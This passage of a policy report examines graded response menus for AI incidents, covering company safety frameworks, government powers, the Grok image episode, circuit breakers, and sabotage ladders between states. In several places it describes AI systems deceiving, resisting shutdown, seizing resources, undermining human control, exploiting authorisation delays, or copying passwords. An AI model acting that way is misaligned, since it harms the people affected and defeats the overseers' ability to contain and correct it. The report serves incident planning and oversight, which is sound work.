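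The effect gives whoever writes a menu some influence over which option people choose. Suppose the agency in the agent-service case added a fifth tier that shut down the data centres running the service. Officials might rarely choose it, but a worldwide suspension would no longer be the most extreme option. Simonson and Tversky's participants were buying cameras, however, and officials responding to an emergency may think harder about each option.

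American military officers have reportedly used the effect deliberately. On 27 December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and officials gave President Trump a list of possible responses, including strikes on missile sites, Iranian ships and Iranian-backed militias in Iraq. According to a *New York Times* report carried by Firstpost, the Pentagon added the killing of Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful commander, mainly to make the other options seem reasonable, as Pentagon officials had often done with earlier presidents.

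At first the list worked as intended. Trump rejected the extreme option of killing Soleimani and instead approved air strikes that killed about two dozen militia fighters. Iran considered the strikes out of proportion, and protesters, many of them from Iranian-backed militias, attacked the US embassy in Baghdad. After watching the attack on television, Trump chose the extreme option, and an American drone killed Soleimani on 3 January 2020.

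This account comes from what officials said afterwards, and they did not all agree. An unnamed senior official gave a similar account in The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020). But MSNBC reported that the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had made clear that he favoured killing Soleimani. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called some of the claims in the *Times* report false without saying which. *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* (2020), an essay from the American think tank CNAS, presents the idea that officials hoped to push Trump towards a middle course only as a possibility.

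Trump had been interested in Soleimani since the start of his presidency, so he might have thought of attacking him without the list. If the *Times* account is right, though, officials included an option they did not want him to choose and were unprepared when he did. The case also shows how a middle response can lead to a severe one. The militia strikes helped provoke the embassy attack, which persuaded Trump to go further.

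### Options for backing down

Options for reducing a confrontation can go unused. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, which were described to it without numbers or rankings. Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them.

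No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The most accommodating choice was "Return to Start Line", in 6.9 per cent of decisions. The models sometimes became less violent from one turn to the next, but they never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation.

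Another reason may be that the game ended with a winner and a loser, so a model trying to win had little to gain from surrendering. Newer models have replaced the three he tested and may behave differently. His result is still a reason not to treat the mild options in a plan as evidence that the plan is mild.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes an answer that resembles the compromise effect. In one scenario, Chinese strikes are destroying American nuclear forces, and a language model must choose one of five responses. The model rejects a nuclear first strike as disproportionate and doing nothing as inadequate, and recommends a nuclear threat, the second most severe option on the list. A single answer can't show that the list influenced the model. To find out, researchers would need to remove the first strike from the list and check whether the model still recommended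 the threat.

### Who took part

None of these experiments tested the people who would respond to a serious AI incident. SIGNAL's players included volunteers from a Berkeley research laboratory and people paid to do small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Jensen and Valeriano surveyed the general public, and the Taser studies observed police officers. Lin-Greenberg's security professionals come closest, but they were responding to a lost aircraft.

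Ordinary players may be a reasonable guide to how officials would choose. Reddie and Goldblum found little difference in overall nuclear use between games with more players who had worked in national security and games with fewer. But players with that background were more likely to use high-yield weapons. Some of them were probably quite junior, and the study did not compare senior officials with everyone else, so it gives no strong reason to expect a cabinet minister to show more or less restraint.

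The tasks differ from an AI incident more than the participants differ from the people who would handle one. A SIGNAL player makes decisions alone, whereas several companies and agencies may share responsibility for an AI service and disagree about what to do. Players don't have to determine whether they are dealing with an attack or a software fault, and they have no customers who depend on what they are about to switch off. The game also ends after five rounds, so nobody has to decide months later whether a restriction is still necessary.

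The nuclear and cyber experiments also have no correct answer against which to judge a choice. Researchers can count how often people used a smaller weapon, but not how often doing nothing would have been a mistake. In an AI incident, investigators might eventually learn that agents were copying passwords from a water utility while officials hesitated, or that a faulty update had caused the whole problem and a one-hour restriction would have been enough.

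## Which plans for AI incidents are graded today?

A plan for AI incidents is a graded menu only if it gives officials prepared responses of different severity. Many plans have tiers, but the tiers usually describe how capable a model is, how worrying the evidence has become or how much harm an incident has done. Officials using such a plan may know which of five levels they are at and still have to improvise a response. Officials can order a one-hour restriction, for example, only if somebody has worked out how to impose one, and few published plans include that detail.

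### The measures available

*Deployment Corrections* set out an early graded plan in 2023, with options ranging from blocking single users to full shutdown. Between those ends, a developer can admit only approved users, limit how often anyone can use the model, take away its tools, filter its answers or forbid a risky use.

AI companies have used measures from across this range:

- **Blocking users.** In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It closed the group's accounts over some ten days as it identified them.
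- **Removing a function.** In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people, after it had produced historically inaccurate ones. Google began to restore the function six months later, at first for some paying users.
- **Rolling back.** In April 2025 OpenAI returned to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model within days of an update, because the new version flattered users excessively.
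- **Withdrawing a model.** Microsoft did this with Tay and Meta with Galactica.

A rollback can remove a fault completely while customers keep a working service, so it may be milder and more effective than restricting functions. But it needs an earlier version without the fault, and it does nothing about passwords that agents have already copied.

All these measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), other people can run their own copies, which the company cannot restrict or recall. O'Brien, Ee and Williams therefore advised developers to keep control of access to their most capable models.

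### What the developers' frameworks grade

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework for managing severe risks, and all three frameworks mainly grade capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four main thresholds. A model can reach one without anything having gone wrong, for instance if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to use and the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry.

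Anthropic promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. In others, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a firmer promise to pause if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

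The policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that abandoning "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger grows gradually and there is no single moment when a company has to stop. The worry was about decisions on developing models, but it also applies to incidents. Officials who can always choose a slightly stronger restriction may never have to consider suspending the service.

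Anthropic has published one small graded response, a non-binding plan it described in 2024 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Staff would first try to fix the weakness. If they could not do so immediately, they would change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits, and human reviewers would handle cases that needed judgement. The plan appears in the policy history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that a separate plan, for complying with Californian law, describes how Anthropic would respond to a safety incident.

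OpenAI grades both capabilities and incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has three capability tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In the lowest cyber tier, a model either offers little beyond what is publicly available or helps with known methods of attack. A model in the highest tier might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, judge its severity and alert the right teams, which contain the incident and look for its cause. The public description doesn't list the severity levels or the measures that go with them.

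OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in was more graded than anything in its framework, but it began with the severe step, halting the riskiest research jobs. OpenAI then fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way of running code. It gave priority to safety research when moving jobs to more secure systems. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, was still on hold in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing a new version of its older risk framework.

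Stopping everything and then restoring it in stages gives investigators time before they have to decide which parts are safe. OpenAI could do this because the jobs were its own research, so stopping them delayed its work but did not cut off a hospital. In the agent-service case, the same approach would do most of its harm in the first few hours, when officials know least.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a "response plan" that begins when tests or expert assessments suggest that a model may soon reach a critical capability level. Staff then study the risk and decide which safeguards to add. If the model is well short of that level and the risk is acceptable, they may instead adjust the alert. Google also uses information from incidents to update its risk assessments. Many of its safeguards, such as verifying users and limiting what a model can do, would also work as middle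 options in an incident, but the framework matches them to capability levels, not to the severity of an incident.

A model's capability is a poor guide to how severe the response to an incident should be. A fairly weak model can do serious harm if a hospital has given it control of patient records. A fault in a very capable model may affect only the layout of its answers. Companies can use capability tiers to decide which safeguards to build before release and which models to watch most closely. After something goes wrong, officials also need to know what the system is connected to and what they can switch off.

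### Warning levels and degrees of harm

Two proposals from outside the AI companies deal directly with loss of control, but neither provides a menu of responses. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes five warning levels above normal operation. It lists seven signs to look for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

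| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 1. Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2. Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3. High | A consistent pattern of incidents across different deployments or uses |
| 4. Severe | Widespread incidents, measurable harm or evidence of strategic concealment |
| 5. Emergency | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale |

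The levels are supposed to help governments and companies agree before a crisis on how to respond, much as Britain's terrorism threat levels guide security staff. But the paper attaches no measures to them, and they mostly describe the state of AI systems in general. If the level rose from 2 to 3, the director in the agent-service case would have more reason to worry but would not know whether to restrict functions or suspend the service. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and may act too fast for people to contain. If so, someone would need to prepare the measures at a lower level.

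*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades outcomes into three degrees. Apollo reviewed 130 works, drew 12 scenarios from them and compared how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that American agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction, after which no response is possible.

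Apollo wants different legal duties and responses for each degree, because treating them alike could lead to overreaction to minor failures and poor preparation for serious ones. Its main practical advice is to set limits in advance on where an AI system operates, what tools it has and what it may do. Operators could tighten the same limits during an incident. For example, the second tier of the agent-service menu would include removing the agents' permission to open accounts. Apollo also calls for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. But its three degrees classify harm, and even a deviation could warrant anything from closer monitoring to withdrawing a product. Gruetzemacher comes closer to a menu by sorting the responses themselves into classes.

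### What governments can order

China has the most developed official scheme for classifying AI incidents. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. That September, a national standards committee, TC260, issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines also propose procedures for four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. The levels grade the incident, but companies can use them to decide how strongly to respond.

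Chinese law also contains some graded measures. Under rules from 2023, a company that finds a user breaking the law with its AI service must take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or ending the user's service. Regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct a problem, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Under China's general emergency law, officials who have several measures available should prefer the one that does the least damage to people's rights. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese AI rules mainly address harmful content and security, and cover catastrophic risks much less.

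In early 2026 Chinese regulators used a middle option against OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread rapidly through technology companies and local governments. A national cybersecurity centre warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, while an industry alliance advised organisations on using it safely. The restriction resembles the third tier in the agent-service menu, a suspension in selected sectors. It also shows that a government can sometimes restrict the users of an open-source system when nobody can withdraw the system.

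The European Commission gained graded enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

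The Act does not match these measures to classes of incident, and they suit long-term supervision better than an emergency. For instance, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Act's voluntary code of practice has capability tiers and sets shorter reporting deadlines for more serious incidents, but these deadlines do not determine what officials should do with the reports. The main US state laws, in California and New York, also focus on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

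The US federal government has already tried a partial restriction. On 12 June 2026, citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, both inside and outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Free Press Journal reported that the order took effect immediately. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day, apparently because it had no reliable way to separate foreign users from Americans.

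On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after what Fortune (2026) described as two weeks of work with the company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. If a company cannot carry out a middle option, it may end up with the severe one. Here, a way to check nationality, prepared in advance, might have kept American customers connected.

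Several bills before Congress would give officials new powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, with its wide range of possible orders, comes closest to a menu, but somebody would still have to prepare the measures within that range. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three other proposals, all of which would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards. Its main power over a dangerous model is to block it.
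- **The MONITOR Act** would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model. That is a decision about release, and does not by itself provide a milder way to deal with a fault discovered later.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit lies between a report and a block, but it would not contain agents that are already copying passwords.

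Most countries are at an earlier stage. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems can do once in use. For dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends keeping human takeover, reduced functions, rollback and shutdown available as options.

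### The Grok images of January 2026

Governments with different powers responded to the same incident involving Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. At the end of December 2025, large numbers of users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

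| Date (2026) | Who acted | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Gave X 72 hours to report what it had done | X removed about 3,500 items and 600 accounts |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | Opened a formal investigation on 26 January |
| 9 January | X | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users | Added stricter limits on 14 January |
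| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok | Lifted the block, with conditions, on 1 February |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok | Lifted the block on 23 January |
| 12 January | United Kingdom | Opened an investigation into X | Data protection regulator opened another on 3 February |
| 14 January | California | Opened an investigation into xAI | Ordered xAI on 16 January to stop producing such images |
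| 14 January | X | Stopped Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothing | Applied the limit to paying users too |
| 15–16 January | Philippines | Blocked Grok | Lifted the block on 21 January |

The obvious middle option was to switch off the editing of real people's photographs and leave the rest of Grok running, but only the company could do that directly. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices demanding better safeguards, and it blocked Grok after deciding that the company's replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse. Local internet providers could cut off the chatbot's website but not individual functions within it, so the block also stopped harmless uses. Anyone with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, could still get round it.

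Investigations left the service running, but in Britain more severe steps remained possible. The communications regulator, Ofcom, could eventually fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block it. Sarah Rogers, a senior official at the US State Department, responded that nothing was off the table if Britain banned X. Even a mild response can therefore provoke a political dispute, as Britain's investigation did without restricting any of the service's functions.

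The blocks were the most severe measures governments took, but they were short. The Philippines lifted its block after less than a week, Malaysia after 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks. In each case the company had promised or made changes, which gave officials a reason to restore access. Google's much milder restriction on Gemini had lasted months. A severe response with a clear condition for ending it can therefore be easier to lift than a mild one that depends on engineers solving a difficult problem.

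It is harder to tell which response worked. X tightened its limits on 14 January, after two countries had blocked Grok and others had threatened penalties, so any of these may have contributed. The limits were also incomplete. On 3 February Reuters published tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when reporters told it that those people did not consent. By then all three countries that had blocked Grok had lifted their blocks.

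## Does it matter who or what is on the other side?

Everyone knew where the Grok images came from, but in the agent-service case officials must choose a tier before they know whether the cause is a software fault, a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system working against its operators.

A graded response can limit damage whatever the cause of an incident. The source still matters, because the response can get someone to stop only if there is someone behind the incident who can be persuaded.

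### Accidents and criminals

Graded response options are easiest to justify after an accident, when the only reasons to grade the response are proportion and cost. There is no adversary to embolden, so officials who restrict too little at first can restrict more later, or lift the measure early without looking weak. Waiting still does harm if the fault spreads in the meantime.

Criminals can react, but they usually lose little when a service goes down. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario, played by senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. A developer in that position can close the criminals' accounts or check users' identities, which may stop attacks even if the criminals still want to carry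 them out. Some criminals will move to another model. The main reason to choose a milder measure here is that it spares legitimate users.

### Circuit breakers and stepwise measures

Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 is the fullest attempt to match responses to sources. It covers loss of control in the narrow sense and separates two situations in which people could regain control by sacrificing a great deal. In accidental loss of control, the trouble comes from how AI systems are connected or how fast they act. For example, many agents might compete for electricity and drain the supply before anyone can step in. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

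For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, because disconnecting the systems from each other ends the problem. A breaker could work within one facility, across a country or worldwide. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. The systems should restart in a "safe mode" while staff check them.

Against an adversarial system he recommends stepwise measures that officials order deliberately, with each step up needing approval from a higher level of authority. Both kinds of response come in three classes:

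| Class | When it applies | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: stepwise measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | The incident does not justify significant limits on critical infrastructure | Automatic off switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the hostile one |
| **1** | It justifies significant limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Splitting or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, coordinated international action |
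| **2** | It justifies widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries at once, disconnecting infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

These classes are very broad. All four tiers of the agent-service menu would probably fall in Class 0, because the company can carry them out itself without shutting down anyone's infrastructure. Gruetzemacher also expects a sharp jump at the top of that class, since an incident too large for one data centre is unlikely to involve only two or three. Class 1 would therefore need its own middle options, or officials could face the same gap that American presidents found in the early nuclear plans.

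He would move up a class when the harm from the incident is roughly as large as the harm the response would do. Class 2 measures could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so he reserves them for the highest level of escalation, when humanity is about to lose power over its own future.

Gruetzemacher takes the idea of a ladder from Kahn and Schelling, but notes that in this setting it is "less about signaling and more about proportionality and authorization gates". This avoids a major weakness of the nuclear version, which depended on an enemy interpreting each step correctly. Here the ladder mainly constrains the officials who use it, because they have to weigh a measure's downsides against the harm it would prevent and get approval from someone more senior.

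He does suggest that believable containment plans might deter a hostile AI system from trying to take control, but deterrence is hard to rely on when officials may not know the system's goals.

### Slow steps and false alarms

Requiring several levels of authorisation protects the public from a hasty shutdown, but each level takes time. An AI system working against its operators could use the delay to make itself harder to contain. However, an immediate shutdown in response to a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

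An example with invented numbers shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose that shutting down networks and power would cost $200 billion and would prevent $1,000 billion of harm if the alarm is real. Officials can act now or investigate for a day. The investigation would settle whether the alarm is real, but the delay would lower the chance that a shutdown works from 100 to 70 per cent.

If they act now, they lose $200 billion whether or not the alarm is real. If they investigate first, they lose nothing on a false alarm, but on a real one they pay $200 billion for the shutdown and face a 30 per cent chance of the full harm, for a total expected loss of $500 billion.

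| Chance that the alarm is real | Expected loss: shut down now | Expected loss: investigate first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| 40% | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 60% | $200 billion | $300 billion |

Officials should therefore wait if they think the chance is below 40 per cent. A middle option, such as a restriction that causes little disruption, can raise that threshold. If it held the system back during the investigation, so that a later shutdown still had a 90 per cent chance of working, the threshold would rise to about 67 per cent. But if a day's delay made a shutdown useless, officials should act at once whenever the chance was above 20 per cent. The case for slow steps depends on whether the early steps contain the problem.

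Preparation also changes the calculation. Gruetzemacher wants governments to build up reserves of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders who know that society can cope will be more willing to order a shutdown. If reserves halved the cost of a shutdown to $100 billion, acting at once would make sense above a probability of 25 per cent instead of 40.

The arithmetic is a poor guide when the possible harm is human extinction. Any figure large enough to represent that loss would justify a shutdown even when the probability is tiny, and officials who followed it could cause one disaster after another by responding to false alarms. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, though his summary lists some for accidental incidents. He makes an exception for a breaker with an extreme threshold, in case a loss of control has left people unable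 to respond.

He also admits that officials are unlikely to get high-confidence verification quickly, although he requires it for Class 2. He thinks governments can install circuit breakers at the lower levels now with little political difficulty, because they resemble safety devices in other industries. Stepwise measures against a hostile system are harder to prepare because they need national-security-level authorisation.

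### How blame changes the response

In a series of exercises at RAND, players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people, in groups of 11 to 14, played the American president's senior security advisers. Seventeen of the participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

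In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had established that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

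Players wanted quite different things depending on the culprit:

- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war, respond forcefully and try to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan.
- **Terrorists.** They might build a broad international coalition and would want China in it.
- **An AI system outside anyone's control.** They would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

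The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for its help with a global emergency. These responses differ in severity, but they differ more in whether they treat China as a partner or a target. A menu that ranks responses only by severity would not have helped the players make that choice.

When the players were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they also leaned towards more aggressive responses and were willing to accept more disruption to prevent those attacks.

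Players did find some measures that made sense whatever the source of the incident. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. They included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Players also wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but doubted that the government could do it. Officials can order no-regret measures while investigators are still looking for the source, which is a good reason to put them on the lower tiers of a menu.

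The exercises help find gaps in planning, but they don't test whether graded menus limit escalation. The researchers did not compare groups with and without a menu, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs. Players also learned the answer after one week, whereas real investigators might need months or might never agree.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes another exercise, which combined the possible sources. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Signs of foreign interference then appeared, along with hints that China might have developed AI as capable as people at most tasks. Peter Huang, a participant, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and it seemed impossible to him to write one that covered every case.

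Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends that governments prepare to investigate the source of an AI crisis together with their allies. Britain and the European Union jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. Joint findings carry more political weight, but they may take longer, and if they are wrong, several governments will have made the same false accusation. Even a thorough investigation may not settle what caused a crisis. Chatham House cites the competing accounts of Covid-19's origin, which fed political division and conspiracy theories.

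### A ladder of sabotage between states

A rival government can interpret a limited response and decide to stop, which a software bug can't do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in a plan for dealing with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if one state aggressively tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage its projects before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

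MAIM is the most detailed proposal for graded action against a state over AI. Its trigger is a development project that may not have harmed anyone yet, so it is not a plan for AI incidents, but sabotage could itself cause an incident or look like one. The escalation ladder runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks, such as missile strikes on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI.

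*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that such a ladder has some uses. A rival gets a chance to back down after a small attack, and the attacking state learns whether that attack was enough. If it wasn't, each further step makes the attacker's determination more believable.

Most of the criticism is about whether a rival could know what it must not do. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without people. MIRI replies that research becomes automated gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is itself a clear line. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability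 Problem*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold warns that the plan relies on states observing each other's progress, which could make it unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could prompt a nuclear response. They have not specified the threshold, and no rival seems eager to test it. Governments could clarify the lines by talking. If talking failed, the rival would learn from early sabotage that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility is a danger in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

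The critics also doubted that a victim could tell who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage deters a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. This is reasonable if sabotage works by making projects fail, but it fits badly with using sabotage to send a message. When a training run fails for no obvious reason, the developers may think it was a bug. Even if they suspect sabotage, they don't know what they are supposed to give up, or who would leave them alone if they did. Covert sabotage, the lowest step on the ladder, is therefore the least likely to persuade anyone.

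Conversely, accidents can be mistaken for attacks. If rivals expect covert sabotage from each other, an ordinary fault at a data centre looks more suspicious, and the affected government may retaliate.

Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be strong enough to deter states. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. MIRI expects sabotage mostly to cause delay, since developers can restore a version of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged nuclear equipment in Iran, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, but both kept building AI, though more slowly.

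Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still be useful. It could push a rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival protected its projects and refused to negotiate, others would have better evidence of its intentions.

But strong protection could also remove the intermediate responses. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable. The supporters answer that states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But the weaknesses this leaves would also help thieves, and they might make ordinary AI incidents more common.

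In a later paper, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney accepts that gradual steps could show an opponent where the limits are and leave time to negotiate. But he notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack on it may look more severe than the attacker intended. He estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months, based on multiplying three personal estimates of 70, 60 and 60 per cent that he treats as largely independent.

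Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats practical questions as unsolved, including how countries could explain their escalation ladders to each other and what de-escalation would look like. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that governments still lack crisis procedures for advanced AI like those the superpowers spent decades developing for nuclear weapons. They also warn that even unfounded fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis.

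### The planned line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to set up one such procedure. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, discussed a proposal for mutual warnings shortly before a summit in Washington. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the two countries would create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the next day that the channel was for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

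The governments also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next round was due by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI.

The two sides were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. It would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, and the governments also planned to exchange advice on testing. The September announcements don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

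The channel could be most useful for accidents. If an American company's agents start damaging Chinese networks because of a fault, American officials can tell Beijing about the fault before anyone there concludes that it is an attack. RAND's players wanted a back channel to China for a similar reason, and wanted both sides to learn about the danger beforehand.

Asking the other government privately would help less with a suspected attack, because a guilty government would deny responsibility just as an innocent one would. Technical evidence, such as the addresses of the servers involved, would be more useful, but each side may be reluctant to reveal how it obtained the evidence. Still, a private question is easier to answer calmly than a public accusation.

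### The same tier in two situations

Suppose that at ten o'clock the agency in the agent-service case orders the second tier, which stops the agents from opening accounts or contacting outside servers.

In the accident case, engineers find by noon that a routine update caused the agents to create backup accounts and store copies of passwords on rented servers abroad. The order has already stopped the copying. Hospitals and banks keep most of the service while customers change their passwords. The company withdraws the update, and the agency lifts the restriction that evening. The response has reduced the harm with little disruption, and nobody has taken offence.

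**As a suspected foreign attack.** The order is the same, but by noon analysts have traced the servers to a contractor that works for a foreign intelligence service. A minister tells reporters that the contractor's government has attacked the country's hospitals and that the agency has cut off the servers. If that government is responsible, it now has a reason to use the stolen passwords before customers change them. If it is innocent, it may see the accusation as a pretext and retaliate against foreign technology companies. Either reaction would add to the pressure for the third tier.

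Both accounts could describe the same morning, since the contractor may rent server space to anyone who pays, including the company that runs the agents. If so, the second tier escalated the incident because officials treated it as an attack, but would have calmed it if they had treated it as a fault.

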